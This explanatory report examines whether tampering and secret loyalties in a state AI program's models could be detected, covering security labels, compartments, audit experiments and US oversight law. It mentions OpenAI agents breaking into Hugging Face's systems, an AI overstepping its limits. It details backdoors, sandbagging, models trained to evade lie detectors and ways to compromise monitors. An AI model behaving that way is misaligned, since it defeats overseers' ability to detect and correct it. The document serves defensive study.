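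The remedy is to give everything two labels, one for confidentiality and one for integrity. Sandhu reports that several military products work this way. A page from the public internet could then be rated low on both, while the approved weights could be rated high on both.

Suppose an inspector's software has a high confidentiality label and a low integrity label. It may read every file in the system, because no file has a higher confidentiality label or a lower integrity label than the software. It may write only to files that are both highly secret and unreliable, such as the inspector's own notes. The formal rules therefore let the inspector read everything but not change the approved data, code or weights. They also depend on the inspector not leaking, which a real program cannot take for granted.

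The models also don't specify who assigns the labels. In the version Sandhu describes, only a security officer can change them. Sandhu also describes Steven Lipner's scheme for an ordinary data processing center, in which every program could add to the audit trail, the log of what happened on the system, but only system managers could read it. This protects the log well, but if the head of an AI project appoints both the security officer and the system managers, the head controls the labels and chooses who reads the log.

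Sandhu's examples show how business and the military have tended to see the danger differently. Integrity in a payroll system means that employees cannot change their own salaries, while in a military command system it means that the enemy cannot change a missile's target.

In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that military policy concentrated on preventing disclosure and that its system of labels was not enough to secure integrity. Businesses had long protected their accounts in two other ways. They let employees change important records only through approved procedures that kept the books consistent and left a trace. They also practiced separation of duties, dividing a sensitive task so that no one person could complete it alone.

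Clark and Wilson gave the example of a purchase in which one employee orders the goods, another records their arrival, a third records the invoice and a fourth authorizes payment. One person doing all four jobs could pay an invented company for goods that never came. When four people divide the jobs, that fraud requires a conspiracy. Clark and Wilson also wanted to bar anyone who decides which employees may run a procedure from running it. By that standard, the head of an AI program should not both choose who trains the model and direct the training.

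Government security specialists took the argument seriously. In response, the National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, helped sponsor a three-day workshop in October 1987, recorded in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. In *A New Mandatory Security Policy Combining Secrecy and Integrity*, Karger, Austel and Toll (2000) proposed an IBM model that they said combined secrecy and integrity better than Bell and LaPadula's rules did with Biba's. Secrecy and integrity are therefore logically compatible, but a system designed for secrecy will not automatically provide integrity.

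### Which controls help with both?

Many ordinary security measures make a model harder to steal or alter, but others protect it from theft by removing people or records that could expose a change.

| Control | Effect on theft | Effect on internal tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Few administrators who can change the weights | Fewer people for a spy to recruit | Fewer people who can make a change |
| Two-person approval for copying or editing | A recruited insider cannot act alone | A tamperer cannot act alone, if the second person is independent |
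| Tests that the training staff cannot see | Fewer people who can reveal the tests | Harder to prepare a model to pass them |
| Few readers of training data and code | Fewer people who can reveal methods | Fewer people who can notice a change |
| Few readers of logs | Less exposure of sensitive work | Fewer people who can reconstruct what happened |
| Early destruction of old data and checkpoints | Fewer copies to steal | Less evidence for a later investigation |

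Limits on who can change a model mostly help both to stop spies and to prevent internal tampering. The two aims conflict mainly over who has read access and how long records are kept. A program could sensibly let fifty people read its training data but only five edit it. A program designed only to stop theft has no reason to separate permission to read from permission to edit, because a spy needs only read access.

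Preventing theft can conflict with keeping old records that deter tampering. Davidson told AXRP that a company considering inserting a secret loyalty would have to worry that someone might invent a better test five years later and try it on the stored weights. Surviving records of the training data could expose the company in a similar way. These records can therefore deter tampering even if nobody can interpret them yet. But to an officer concerned only with theft, an old checkpoint that nobody uses is an unnecessary risk.

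### Do compartments also stop the tamperer?

Compartments can also make a conspiracy harder. Someone who wants to alter a model may need help from the people who prepare the data, run the training, test the result and deploy it. If these people work in four separate compartments, the tamperer has to recruit someone in each, and anyone approached could refuse or report it. If each of the four independently had a one-in-five chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them would agree is 1 in 625.

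Davidson accepts this argument. He told AXRP that an ideal conspiracy would include both the team that inserts a loyalty and the team that is supposed to detect it. He therefore sees a reason to keep the two teams apart, so that the training team cannot read the tests and prepare the model to pass them. Forethought likewise recommends that different teams control different stages of development and that several people review all the code.

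This protection comes from separation of duties, which can look very similar to need-to-know because both divide work among people with limited access. But need-to-know limits what each person learns, while separation of duties works only if each person sees enough of the earlier steps to know when to refuse. In Clark and Wilson's example, the employee who authorizes payment relies on records of the order, the delivery and the invoice. Under strict need-to-know rules, that employee might see only an amount and an account number. The payment would still pass through four people, but the fourth would have no records to check it against.

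Compartments restrain a tamperer best when each one has an independent head and receives enough evidence about the others' work to reject it. If one official runs training and another runs testing, neither should be able to appoint, dismiss or exclude the other's staff. It would also help if no one had access to every compartment. Sandhu mentions that in systems with the most sensitive information, sometimes no individual is cleared for everything.

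A government could go further and keep two developers. Davidson suggests that two companies could train models separately and check each other's for secret loyalties. They could also put both models in the same military robot, so that one controlled it and the other could shut it down. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that government employees could use models from several developers to check one another's work. A single national project far ahead of every rival would lose this safeguard. Forethought adds that the project's own audits would be unreliable, partly because the AI systems carrying them out might share the secret loyalty.

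Davidson told AXRP that a single project designed carefully around this risk might be safer than the situation at the time of the interview, when he thought very little restrained either the companies or a government that pressured them. He still preferred several regulated projects.

The restraint largely disappears if one person has authority over every compartment. That person can appoint all four people whose cooperation is needed, so their decisions are no longer independent and the one-in-625 estimate no longer applies. A compartment head may receive an order that makes sense by itself and have no way of learning how it fits with orders to the others. The rule that would stop a junior conspirator from reaching the next compartment also stops honest staff from comparing what they know about their superior.

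The objection also weakens if AI systems do the work, because it assumes that a tamperer needs many people and that some of them will have scruples. Forethought expects advanced AI to remove the need for many people. A leader with exclusive use of AI systems that can develop other AI systems could have them make the change without having to persuade an engineer or worry that a colleague would notice. Dividing the work among four groups of AI systems would add little protection if they all obeyed the same leader.

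Forethought recommends keeping different human teams in control of the stages even after AI can do all the work, and training AI systems to refuse requests to insert secret loyalties or get around security. It also recommends that AI projects log how their staff use AI internally and have people review the logs for attempted tampering. In a classified program, those logs would describe its most secret work, so the program's head would have a legitimate-sounding security reason to choose who reads them.

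## Can people outside the compartment find tampering by testing the model?

Testing a finished model can't reliably show whether someone has altered it. If it could, an agency that received the model could test it for a few weeks and decide for itself whether to trust it, and it would matter much less who had seen the training data. Auditors have found hidden behavior by testing models in experiments, but mostly when they already knew that the model was hiding something. In other cases they succeeded because they had the weights, the training data or permission to retrain the model, none of which people outside a compartment would normally have.

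Researchers call an audit black-box if it uses only a model's inputs and outputs, and white-box if the auditor can also inspect the weights and internal activity.

### Questioning a secretly loyal model

Lamerton and Roger's *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* is the most direct test so far, because its models actually favored one politician. The three models were small by 2026 standards, with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. When a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help the politician, the models encouraged the user in about 70 percent of the researchers' own test conversations. When the action would help a different politician, they encouraged the user in at most 1 percent. They otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants.

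The auditors could talk to the models but not look inside them. Their simplest method was to ask a model whom it served. They also wrote the first words of its answer, or of what looked like its private notes, and let it continue. In another method, they dropped the chat format and had the model continue a text about its own loyalties. They also had it write both the user's side of a conversation and its own. They collected 30 answers for each model, method and level of knowledge.

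| Level | What the auditors knew | Share of answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden aims | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | The same, plus what activates this loyalty | 0% |
| 4 | The same as level 2, plus the politician's name | 0–17%, depending on model and method |
| 5 | Both the name and what activates the loyalty | 18% for the 7-billion-parameter model |

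Knowing what activated the loyalty did not help auditors who didn't know whom it served. Knowing the politician's name did help, and asking the models directly then worked best. Direct questions revealed the loyalty in 10 percent of answers from the smallest and largest models and 17 percent from the middle-sized one.

Even a 10 percent rate would be useful to an auditor, because 30 answers would yield about three clear admissions, enough to make anyone investigate further. But models under pressure also produce false admissions that would satisfy the person asking. An AI judge flagged 106 answers across all the models in the study, and only 71 were real admissions. The researchers could discard the other 35 because they knew which loyalty they were looking for. An auditor from another ministry wouldn't know that, and so couldn't sort the 106 answers the same way.

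Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor in which one AI model holds long conversations with another and looks for bad behavior. At the first four levels, it gave loyal and ordinary models similar scores. At level 5, people who read the transcripts found loyal behavior in 40 to 50 percent of conversations with the three loyal models. But they also found loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of conversations with the unaltered version of the smallest model, which apparently went along with extreme requests from anyone. Changing the politician's name helped to distinguish loyalty from general compliance. When the auditors repeated the five simpler methods at level 5 with four other politicians, the rate fell from 18 percent to between 4 and 8 percent.

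The samples were small, and the loyalty activated less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the researchers' own tests. The auditors may therefore have failed partly because this loyalty was narrow. An auditor would have more signs to notice in a model that favored someone in every kind of task, though each sign might be weaker.

Looking at the training data worked much better. The researchers took three training sets in which one conversation in 8, 16 or 32 taught the loyalty. They had an AI monitor, which wasn't told what to look for, rate 100 random conversations from each set for how concerning they were. Of the conversations it gave the highest rating, 5 of 7, 3 of 5 and 1 of 3, respectively, taught the loyalty. Finding one such conversation would be enough to start an investigation.

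Still, about 12 of the 100 conversations from the first set should have been bad, so the monitor gave its highest rating to fewer than half of the bad ones. Those conversations also encouraged political violence, which would alarm most readers, whereas training examples that merely leave an official's name out of a summary would look ordinary. Lamerton and Roger warn that a more careful attacker might evade such monitoring entirely, and Forethought adds that someone with access to the training pipeline could compromise the monitor itself.

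### Do auditors do better with the weights?

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic gave four teams a model with a hidden aim, without telling them what it was. The model was trying to exploit mistakes in the program that had scored its answers during training. Three of the teams found this out, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Those three had the weights and the training data. The fourth team could only send the model questions, and did not find the aim.

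The three successful teams used several methods, including searches of the training data, unusual prompts and sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. All three had both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. The test also covered only one model and included only one team without that access.

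Sheshadri and colleagues tested many more models by replacing the human teams with an automated auditor. They made 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviors, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The auditor, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

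With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0 percent by having another AI model write dozens of different opening texts, which the audited model then continued without any chat format. The white-box tools did worse, and on the models most resistant to confessing, they did slightly worse on average than chat alone. On the hardest quarter of the models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2 percent.

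In one of the hidden behaviors, the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The automated auditor rarely discovered this by chatting with the model, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the auditor used a tool that made the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor followed this up and identified the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two versions of the model.

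These results weaken the claim that an auditor needs the weights. However, the white-box tools sometimes produced good evidence that the auditor failed to use. In a model that cheated on programming tests, for example, one tool pointed to features about the format of programming problems, but the auditor kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A more capable auditor might learn more from the same access. Results were also mixed in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), where black-box methods worked best in two of the three settings and white-box methods in the third.

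The automated auditor in *AuditBench* also had information that an outside agency would lack, namely that each model had a planted behavior. It therefore never had to decide whether a model was clean.

### False alarms

*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) removed part of that advantage. Its automated auditor read answers from 14 of the *AuditBench* models and could conclude that a model had no hidden behavior. When the questions were direct, the auditor gave an exact or partly correct description 38 percent of the time from three answers, and an exact one 62 percent of the time from 50. But when the models were instructed not to deny having a goal, it rarely recognized that a model had no hidden behavior. Most often it was misled by a vague, harmless-sounding goal that would fit almost any model.

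A human team had even more trouble. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that hide their abilities during tests, which researchers call sandbagging. The team, whose members came from organizations including the UK AI Security Institute, had 160 person-hours to work out which of five models were sandbagging, and could study the models' answers and internal activity. It identified one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three that were not sandbagging.

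The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It found the one it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct example restored the full abilities of every model that had hidden them. But this training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

Taylor and colleagues say their setup represents a malicious developer who wants to fool evaluators, so it resembles a corrupt state program more closely than most audit experiments do. The model makers in their experiment could prepare the models to mislead the people testing them. Outside evaluators who cannot tell an altered model from one that is merely odd will also struggle to persuade a government to shut down an expensive program.

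### Reading or retraining the model

A probe is a small program trained to recognize a pattern in a model's internal activity, such as one that accompanies lying. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), most probes scored above 0.90 on the largest models, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The tested models included one that steered business customers toward a fictional cloud company and denied doing so. An auditor needs access to the model's internals to run a probe, but does not need to know which question will produce a lie.

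Someone who controls the training can also prepare for probes. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) includes a model trained to evade the paper's proposed test, and recommends using the test alongside other checks. The risk of evasion is another reason to keep tests secret from the people who train the model. Forethought still lists whether such methods can detect secret loyalties as a question for future research.

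Testers can also look for a hidden behavior by retraining the model. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a model on blatant examples of the suspected behavior, but change only a small share of its adjustable numbers. A model that already has the behavior in hidden form should learn to show it openly sooner than one that doesn't.

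The first test used five pairs of models, one altered and one clean in each pair. Ten black-box attacks failed to distinguish the altered models from the clean ones. Limited retraining did distinguish them, even though the training examples did not include the conditions that activated the hidden behavior. It also distinguished seven *AuditBench* models from the ordinary model they came from, using examples that were merely related to the hidden behavior.

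The method could suit an auditor who suspects that a model favors the head of a program but does not know when. However, the model loyal to Russia was not among the seven, and Kane and colleagues have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit. The auditor also needs a rough guess at the behavior, as well as clean models or unrelated behaviors for comparison. A developer could in principle offer this kind of retraining without sharing the weights, but few programs would let an outsider train a secret model.

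### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tests may improve these results, but testing has mathematical limits. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on past applications, and it works well. But the company has kept a secret key that it can use to change a few insignificant digits in any application so that the model approves the loan. It can sell this service to applicants.

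Suppose that h is the model the bank should have received, that h̃ is the one with the backdoor, and that both answer either +1 or −1. For any application x, someone with the key can quickly compute a very similar application x′ for which

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if every test T that runs in a reasonable time gives practically the same results for both models:

|Pr[T(h̃) = 1] − Pr[T(h) = 1]| ≈ 0.

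"Reasonable" here means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. In a black-box test, the tester can only submit applications and read the answers, while in a white-box test the tester has a complete description of the model.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that someone can give any such model a backdoor that black-box testing cannot detect. The proof relies on digital signatures, which are easy to check but practically impossible to forge without the key. The backdoor responds only to an input that carries a valid signature, so a tester without the key has almost no chance of finding such an input. This holds even if the tester can compare the model with its clean original, which a real auditor would rarely have.

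Their white-box result is stronger but covers far fewer models. It applies to an older method called random Fourier features and to a simple network with one hidden layer. The attacker uses the correct training program and data and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. Even a tester who has the weights and the training data cannot find the backdoor, provided certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Modern language models have many layers and learn differently. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) confirms that the result covers only very specific algorithms.

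The black-box theorem also applies much better to narrow changes, such as a hidden command that only one official knows, than to broad loyalties. Under its definition, a backdoor is undetectable only if nobody without the key can find even one input on which the backdoored and clean models differ. A model that slants ordinary summaries in a minister's favor differs from a clean one on many ordinary inputs, so its backdoor cannot be undetectable in this sense, though it may still be very hard to recognize.

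Kaneko (2026) proved a more encouraging result in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Suppose an attacker can influence a model only through the labels in its training examples, and uses them to teach it which inputs should set off the backdoor. If the model can learn this rule from a certain number of examples, a defender with as many examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the theory.

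This result offers much less protection against a program's own controllers. An outsider who plants text on the internet can only influence the model through training examples, but someone inside may be able to edit the weights directly or choose the random numbers, and Kaneko's proof does not cover either. The defender also needs the weights and a good collection of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor, and an outside auditor might have neither. Finally, the proof is about reconstructing the rule, which is a different task from noticing that a backdoor exists.

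Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking how the model was trained instead of relying on tests of the finished model. The trainer would have to prove that it ran the approved program correctly, and someone else would supply the random numbers or verify that they were random. They warn that such proofs take far more computing than the training itself. They also expect the method to work much less well when the trainer supplies the expertise as well as the computers, as a state AI program would.

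### Could a secret loyalty be easier to catch than an accidental aim?

A model can also develop harmful aims that nobody intended, which researchers call misalignment. There are several reasons to think a deliberate loyalty would be easier to find than misalignment, but most of them weaken if one classified program is far ahead of every other developer and chooses its own evaluators.

The best reason to think outside testers could find a secret loyalty is that it must have a principal, and there are not many plausible ones. A list of senior officials, company executives and hostile governments might have a few dozen names, or one or two thousand if it included every employee with access to the training systems. Nobody can list all the aims a model might develop by accident. Testers could try the names one by one, since having the politician's name helped auditors in Lamerton and Roger's experiment.

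Lamerton and Roger suggest about 20 automated conversations for each combination of possible principal and activating condition. With 25 principals and 20 conditions, that would take 10,000 conversations, which a government could easily afford. With 2,000 principals and 200 conditions, it would take 8 million, and the researchers consider a search over many possibilities too expensive. The auditors would also have to think of the right condition, which could be a codeword they have never heard.

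This reason still largely holds for a single classified program. The list of suspects may even be shorter, because the most likely ones are the head of the program and the few people above him or her. Outsiders could do much of the testing without seeing the weights, as long as they could question the model freely. The program's own evaluators could do it too, but they would have to list their boss as a suspect.

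Banerjee and Aarne suggest having models from several developers check one another. This should work better against a deliberate loyalty than against an accidental aim, because a single conspirator is unlikely to have altered every model, while similar training could give all of them the same accidental fault. If one program is far ahead, an older model could still detect that a summary had left out a name, but it might not detect favoritism in complicated code or military advice.

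Even several developers may not be independent enough for comparing their models to reveal tampering. *Telling FIBS* considers an auditor who has only models developed in China and asks about politically sensitive subjects on which those models are known to make false statements. Black-box comparison should fail in this case because the other models would not contradict the falsehood. A state with enough power over all its developers could create this problem deliberately.

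Defenders could also practice by giving one of their own models a secret loyalty and studying the signs it leaves. They might learn to recognize an attacker's work this way, but they would need comparable models and enough knowledge of the attacker's methods to copy them. If a single program were in the lead, most of the people who had both would work for the person they were investigating. Outsiders could practice only on weaker models and hope that the signs were similar.

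Logs of how staff use AI are also more useful for catching a loyalty that was deliberately built into a model, because someone has to order it. If AI systems do the technical work, that order is probably written in plain language. Checking it would be much easier than checking everything the systems produce, unless the program's head controls who reads the logs.

Finally, catching a conspirator can prevent that person from trying again. A company can dismiss a researcher who installed a loyalty in its model, report the crime and retrain the model, whereas an aim that arose by accident may return in the next training run. But evaluators cannot dismiss the head of their own program, so a discovery is useful only if they can report it to someone with the power to act and the clearance to hear it.

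### When the controllers run the tests

Controllers who run the evaluations can also decide what the evaluators see. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated a developer who sometimes reported a model's answer to a different input instead of its real answer. Using 1,500 small classifiers, they varied how much of each model an auditor could inspect, how many questions the auditor could ask and how much computing power was available. Access to the model's internals mattered most for catching this deception.

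They also tested lie detection on four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to a single layer of the model gave most of the benefit of internal access. Asking more questions and using more computing power helped only modestly. More access did not always help auditors detect kinds of lies that had not appeared in their training. An evaluator may therefore gain a lot from limited internal access, which could make it easier to agree on an arrangement that does not expose all the weights.

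Outsiders may get little access to an AI model even when it isn't classified. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. A classified program could impose much stricter limits and cite national security.

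### What each kind of access has detected

| Access | What auditors have detected with it | Does a compartment normally withhold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Many planted behaviors, when the auditor knew there was one; a narrow secret loyalty only occasionally, and only when the auditor knew the principal | Not from users, who see answers to their own questions; other outsiders usually get nothing |
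| Weights and internal activity | Many lies by test models; a hidden aim, when auditors also had the training data; no clear success yet against a narrow secret loyalty | Yes, usually more strictly than anything else |
| Permission to retrain the model | Several planted behaviors that the auditor had roughly guessed; hidden abilities, but with false alarms | Yes |
| Training data | Some of the conversations that taught a narrow secret loyalty, when their content was alarming | Yes, from everyone except some of the training staff |
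| Code and history | No secret loyalty in any of these experiments; in theory, complete proof of how training ran could expose changes that no test of the finished model would find | Yes, and often from most of the program's own staff |

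## Who is entitled to look inside a classified program, and what do they see?

Testing a finished model from outside is unreliable, so anyone who wants to rule out internal tampering needs to see the data, code, weights and records behind it. US law entitles several groups outside a secret program to learn about it, including members of Congress, inspectors general and sometimes judges. Most of them would learn what the program is for and what it costs, but not whether someone had altered its model. Their access also depends largely on the president or the head of the department that runs the program, who have every reason to catch a lower official tampering with a model but no reason to expose a change they ordered themselves.

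### Can officials lawfully classify evidence of tampering?

Section 1.7 of the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which is still in force, bars US officials from classifying information to "conceal violations of law, inefficiency, or administrative error", or to prevent embarrassment. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the classification system, set out procedures for appeals under the order in an August 2026 notice. In ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, the office's director confirmed that the order defines the rules for Confidential, Secret and Top Secret information.

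The ban depends on why someone classified the material, which is hard to prove. The head of the invented 2,000-person program restricted some training data to four people, saying it came from an agent abroad. If the files do contain the agent's reports, the head has a lawful reason to classify them. But they could also contain a few hundred altered examples, which only someone who opened the files could find.

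Anyone who lawfully holds classified information may challenge its classification. The order provides for an impartial review, protection from retribution and an appeal to a panel of experts and senior officials. But the 56 post-training staff whom the head excluded do not hold the files, so they cannot challenge their classification. Even a successful challenge changes only who may read the information. The panel exists to support the president, who can rewrite the order. Former CIA and Defense Department officials explain in Just Security's *Dispelling Myths* that administrations of both parties have claimed that the president owns and controls classified information, and that Congress and the courts have very little power to interfere.

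AI may soon help make classification decisions. According to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, the deputy defense secretary ordered a trial of AI-aided classification tools in October 2026. If the trial succeeds, the tools will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions. Anyone who could secretly alter them would have some influence over which files the rest of the government may read.

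### What does Congress learn?

The National Security Act requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, and to report illegal ones promptly. Agencies must also give the committees material they request, as far as protecting sensitive sources and methods allows. A committee could ask an intelligence agency for a model's training records, but the agency would be the first to judge whether they were too sensitive to hand over.

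Stricter rules apply to covert action. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* defines it as secret government activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad. The president must approve each action in a written finding, which may not authorize anything illegal, and normally reports it to both committees before the action begins.

In extraordinary circumstances, the president may instead tell only eight members of Congress, known as the Gang of Eight. They are the chairs and ranking minority members of the two committees, and the leaders of both parties in each chamber. The other committee members get a general description. After 180 days, the president must either show the finding to all committee members or give the eight a new written reason for not doing so. The law sets no limit on how often the president can renew the restriction.

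Congress created this procedure in 1980, during the Iran hostage crisis, and intended it for rare cases. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, critics say presidents have overused it, and that the eight cannot take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss what they hear with colleagues. Supporters reply that the eight can complain directly to the president and use their influence over funding. Congress cannot veto a covert action, but it can refuse to refill the CIA reserve fund that usually provides the initial money.

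Even the full rules on covert action would not cover most ways of altering a state's own model. Training a model in Virginia and slanting its summaries in favor of a US official are not attempts to influence conditions abroad, so neither requires a presidential finding. The statute forbids covert action intended to influence US politics, but it gives Congress no way to check whether a model has that effect.

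For secret military programs, the defense secretary largely decides what Congress learns. Under section 119 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, the Defense Department may not start a special access program until 30 days after it has notified the armed services and appropriations committees and the latter's defense subcommittees. The section also describes an annual report with a brief description of each program, its major milestones and its costs, but the August 2025 edition of the Code notes that a 2016 law ended this requirement after 2021.

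The secretary may leave information out of these reports if including it would harm national security. Programs treated this way are called "waived". The secretary must then give the missing information to the chair and ranking minority member of each defense committee, at most twelve people in total, but the statute does not entitle them to bring an engineer.

A reader of the complete report would still learn very little about tampering. An entry such as "Adapted a commercial model for intelligence analysts, $40 million" would be accurate whether or not someone had tampered with the model. Section 119 also does not mention sub-compartments, so its text would allow the head of the invented program to restrict access to the training data to four people without telling Congress, as long as the department had already reported the program itself.

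Similar rules for nuclear-security programs let the responsible administrator waive the 30-day wait, but the administrator must tell the leaders of the defense committees why. Congress has also tried to close a gap involving programs that put extra limits on access without using the special access label. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarizes federal law, neither the defense secretary nor the director of national intelligence may cut off the defense committees' access to certain classified programs. This protects the committees' right to know about a program, but they would still need people who can examine a model.

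### Inspectors general and cleared whistleblowers

Inspectors general, who investigate waste, fraud and abuse inside their own departments, have the best legal tools of any existing overseer for finding a hidden change. The Inspector General Act of 1978 gives them access to all of their department's records and lets them hire outside experts. Training data, code, logs and probably weights count as records, so an inspector general could in principle hire machine learning engineers to examine all of them.

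The defense secretary can stop the department's inspector general from starting or finishing an investigation that requires access to intelligence or other highly sensitive matters, if the secretary considers this necessary for national security. The inspector general must report the order to Congress within 30 days, and the secretary must then explain it. The CIA director has a similar power and must give the intelligence committees reasons within seven days. Blocking an investigation this way therefore leaves a record in Congress, and a program head would need the secretary or director to cooperate.

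The president can also remove inspectors general. The law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice with detailed reasons, but in January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them at once without that notice. That September a federal judge found that the dismissals had broken the law, but declined to reinstate the inspectors because the president could give notice and dismiss them again. An inspector general can therefore investigate a program head fairly safely, but has much less protection if the evidence implicates the president.

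Inspectors general also receive complaints from cleared employees. Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, an employee may report an "urgent concern", such as a flagrant abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint seems credible, and the agency head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects it, the employee may take it directly to the committees, but must first tell the agency head and follow instructions for contacting the committees securely.

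This route would help the engineer in the invented program who grew suspicious of an unusually long training run. She could report her suspicion to the inspector general without entering the sub-compartment, and the inspector general could then ask to see the files there. She would still have little to report, because a long training run is not a flagrant abuse. The inspector general would have to think it worth a dispute with the program's head.

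Workers at private companies have different protections. According to National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors*, two laws protect contractors' employees who tell Congress about abuse or lawbreaking in a federal contract, but neither applies to elements of the intelligence community. Another statute forbids reprisals against people who work for intelligence agencies, including contractors, but leaves enforcement to the president.

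### Could a judge order the government to open its files?

A person harmed by an altered model could try to sue, but would first have to show that the model probably caused the harm. The evidence would be in government files, and the government can withhold it under the state secrets privilege.

The Supreme Court set out the modern form of this privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), a case brought by the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash. The Air Force refused to give them the accident report because the aircraft had been testing secret equipment. The Court held that the head of the department must claim the privilege personally after considering the matter. A judge then decides whether disclosure would create a reasonable danger to national security, but should not always insist on reading the documents, even in private.

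Judges can appoint technical experts, though in a case about a state's AI model the experts would normally need clearances from the executive branch. If the judge accepts the government's claim that evidence is a state secret, neither side may use that evidence, and the case often ends. The government declassified the *Reynolds* accident report decades after the case. According to the victims' families, the report described careless maintenance and contained no military secrets.

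### Why a briefing can't verify a model

Suppose the head of the invented program briefs a senator. He describes what the model does, shows her its test scores and assures her that nobody has tampered with it. She would hear and see the same things if he had altered the model himself. To find out whether he had, she would need engineers to spend several weeks examining the training data, weights and records on a computer approved to hold the weights. A briefing lasts an hour or two, and she may have to leave her notes behind.

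Members of Congress do not need security clearances, but their staff do, and the executive branch must also approve staff access to a special access program. A senator with an excellent technical adviser might therefore have to attend a briefing without them.

| Who may look | Who decides whether they are told | Can they bring technical staff? | Could they see data, code or weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
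| Full intelligence committees | The president and agency heads, under a duty to report | Cleared staff, if the agency admits them | They can ask, but the agency may object that the material is too sensitive |
| Gang of Eight | The president | Critics say that members cannot even consult their lawyers | Not from the briefing |
| Leaders of the defense committees, for waived programs | The defense secretary | The statute gives them no right to | The statute requires only descriptions, milestones, costs and similar information |
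| Inspectors general | They have a right to records, unless the head of the department blocks them | Yes, including hired experts | Yes, in principle |
| Cleared whistleblowers | They report what they already know | No | Only what their own job shows them |
| Judges | The government claims the privilege, and the judge rules on it | Experts, usually with clearances from the executive | Possibly, but a judge may rule without looking |

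### Evaluators who work for the president

Congress lacks engineers and could rely on the government's own AI evaluators, but Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman argue in an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, that these evaluators have a conflict of interest. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the National Security Agency and other agencies' testing teams all belong to the executive branch. They have good reason to look for hidden loyalty to a foreign state or an AI company, but no comparable reason to look for loyalty to executive branch officials. Because their results are classified, outsiders cannot check what they looked for.

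Dillingham and colleagues also think the executive could get a company to alter a model. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four leading AI laboratories worth up to $200 million each. The executive can also refuse export licenses for chips or bring an antitrust case. A company might even slant its model without being asked, if it expects a favorable model to win contracts. As a precedent for pressure on private companies, Dillingham and colleagues cite the Biden administration's efforts to have social media platforms remove posts. An appeals court called these efforts unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed because the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, without deciding whether there had been coercion.

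Universities, nonprofits and companies publish audits of commercial models, so Dillingham and colleagues go too far in claiming that every institution able to evaluate frontier models sits inside the executive. The claim is much more accurate for a model that an agency has adapted on a classified network, because those outsiders cannot reach it. Dillingham and colleagues show that the executive has the means and a motive to put a secret loyalty into a model, but they give no example of it doing so.

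Recent policy has strengthened the executive's role. An order that Trump signed on June 2, 2026 set up a classified process to measure what AI models can do in cyberattacks. These measurements do not show whom a model serves. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*. Companies take part voluntarily (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). A separate memo that month told agencies to guard frontier models and data centers from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

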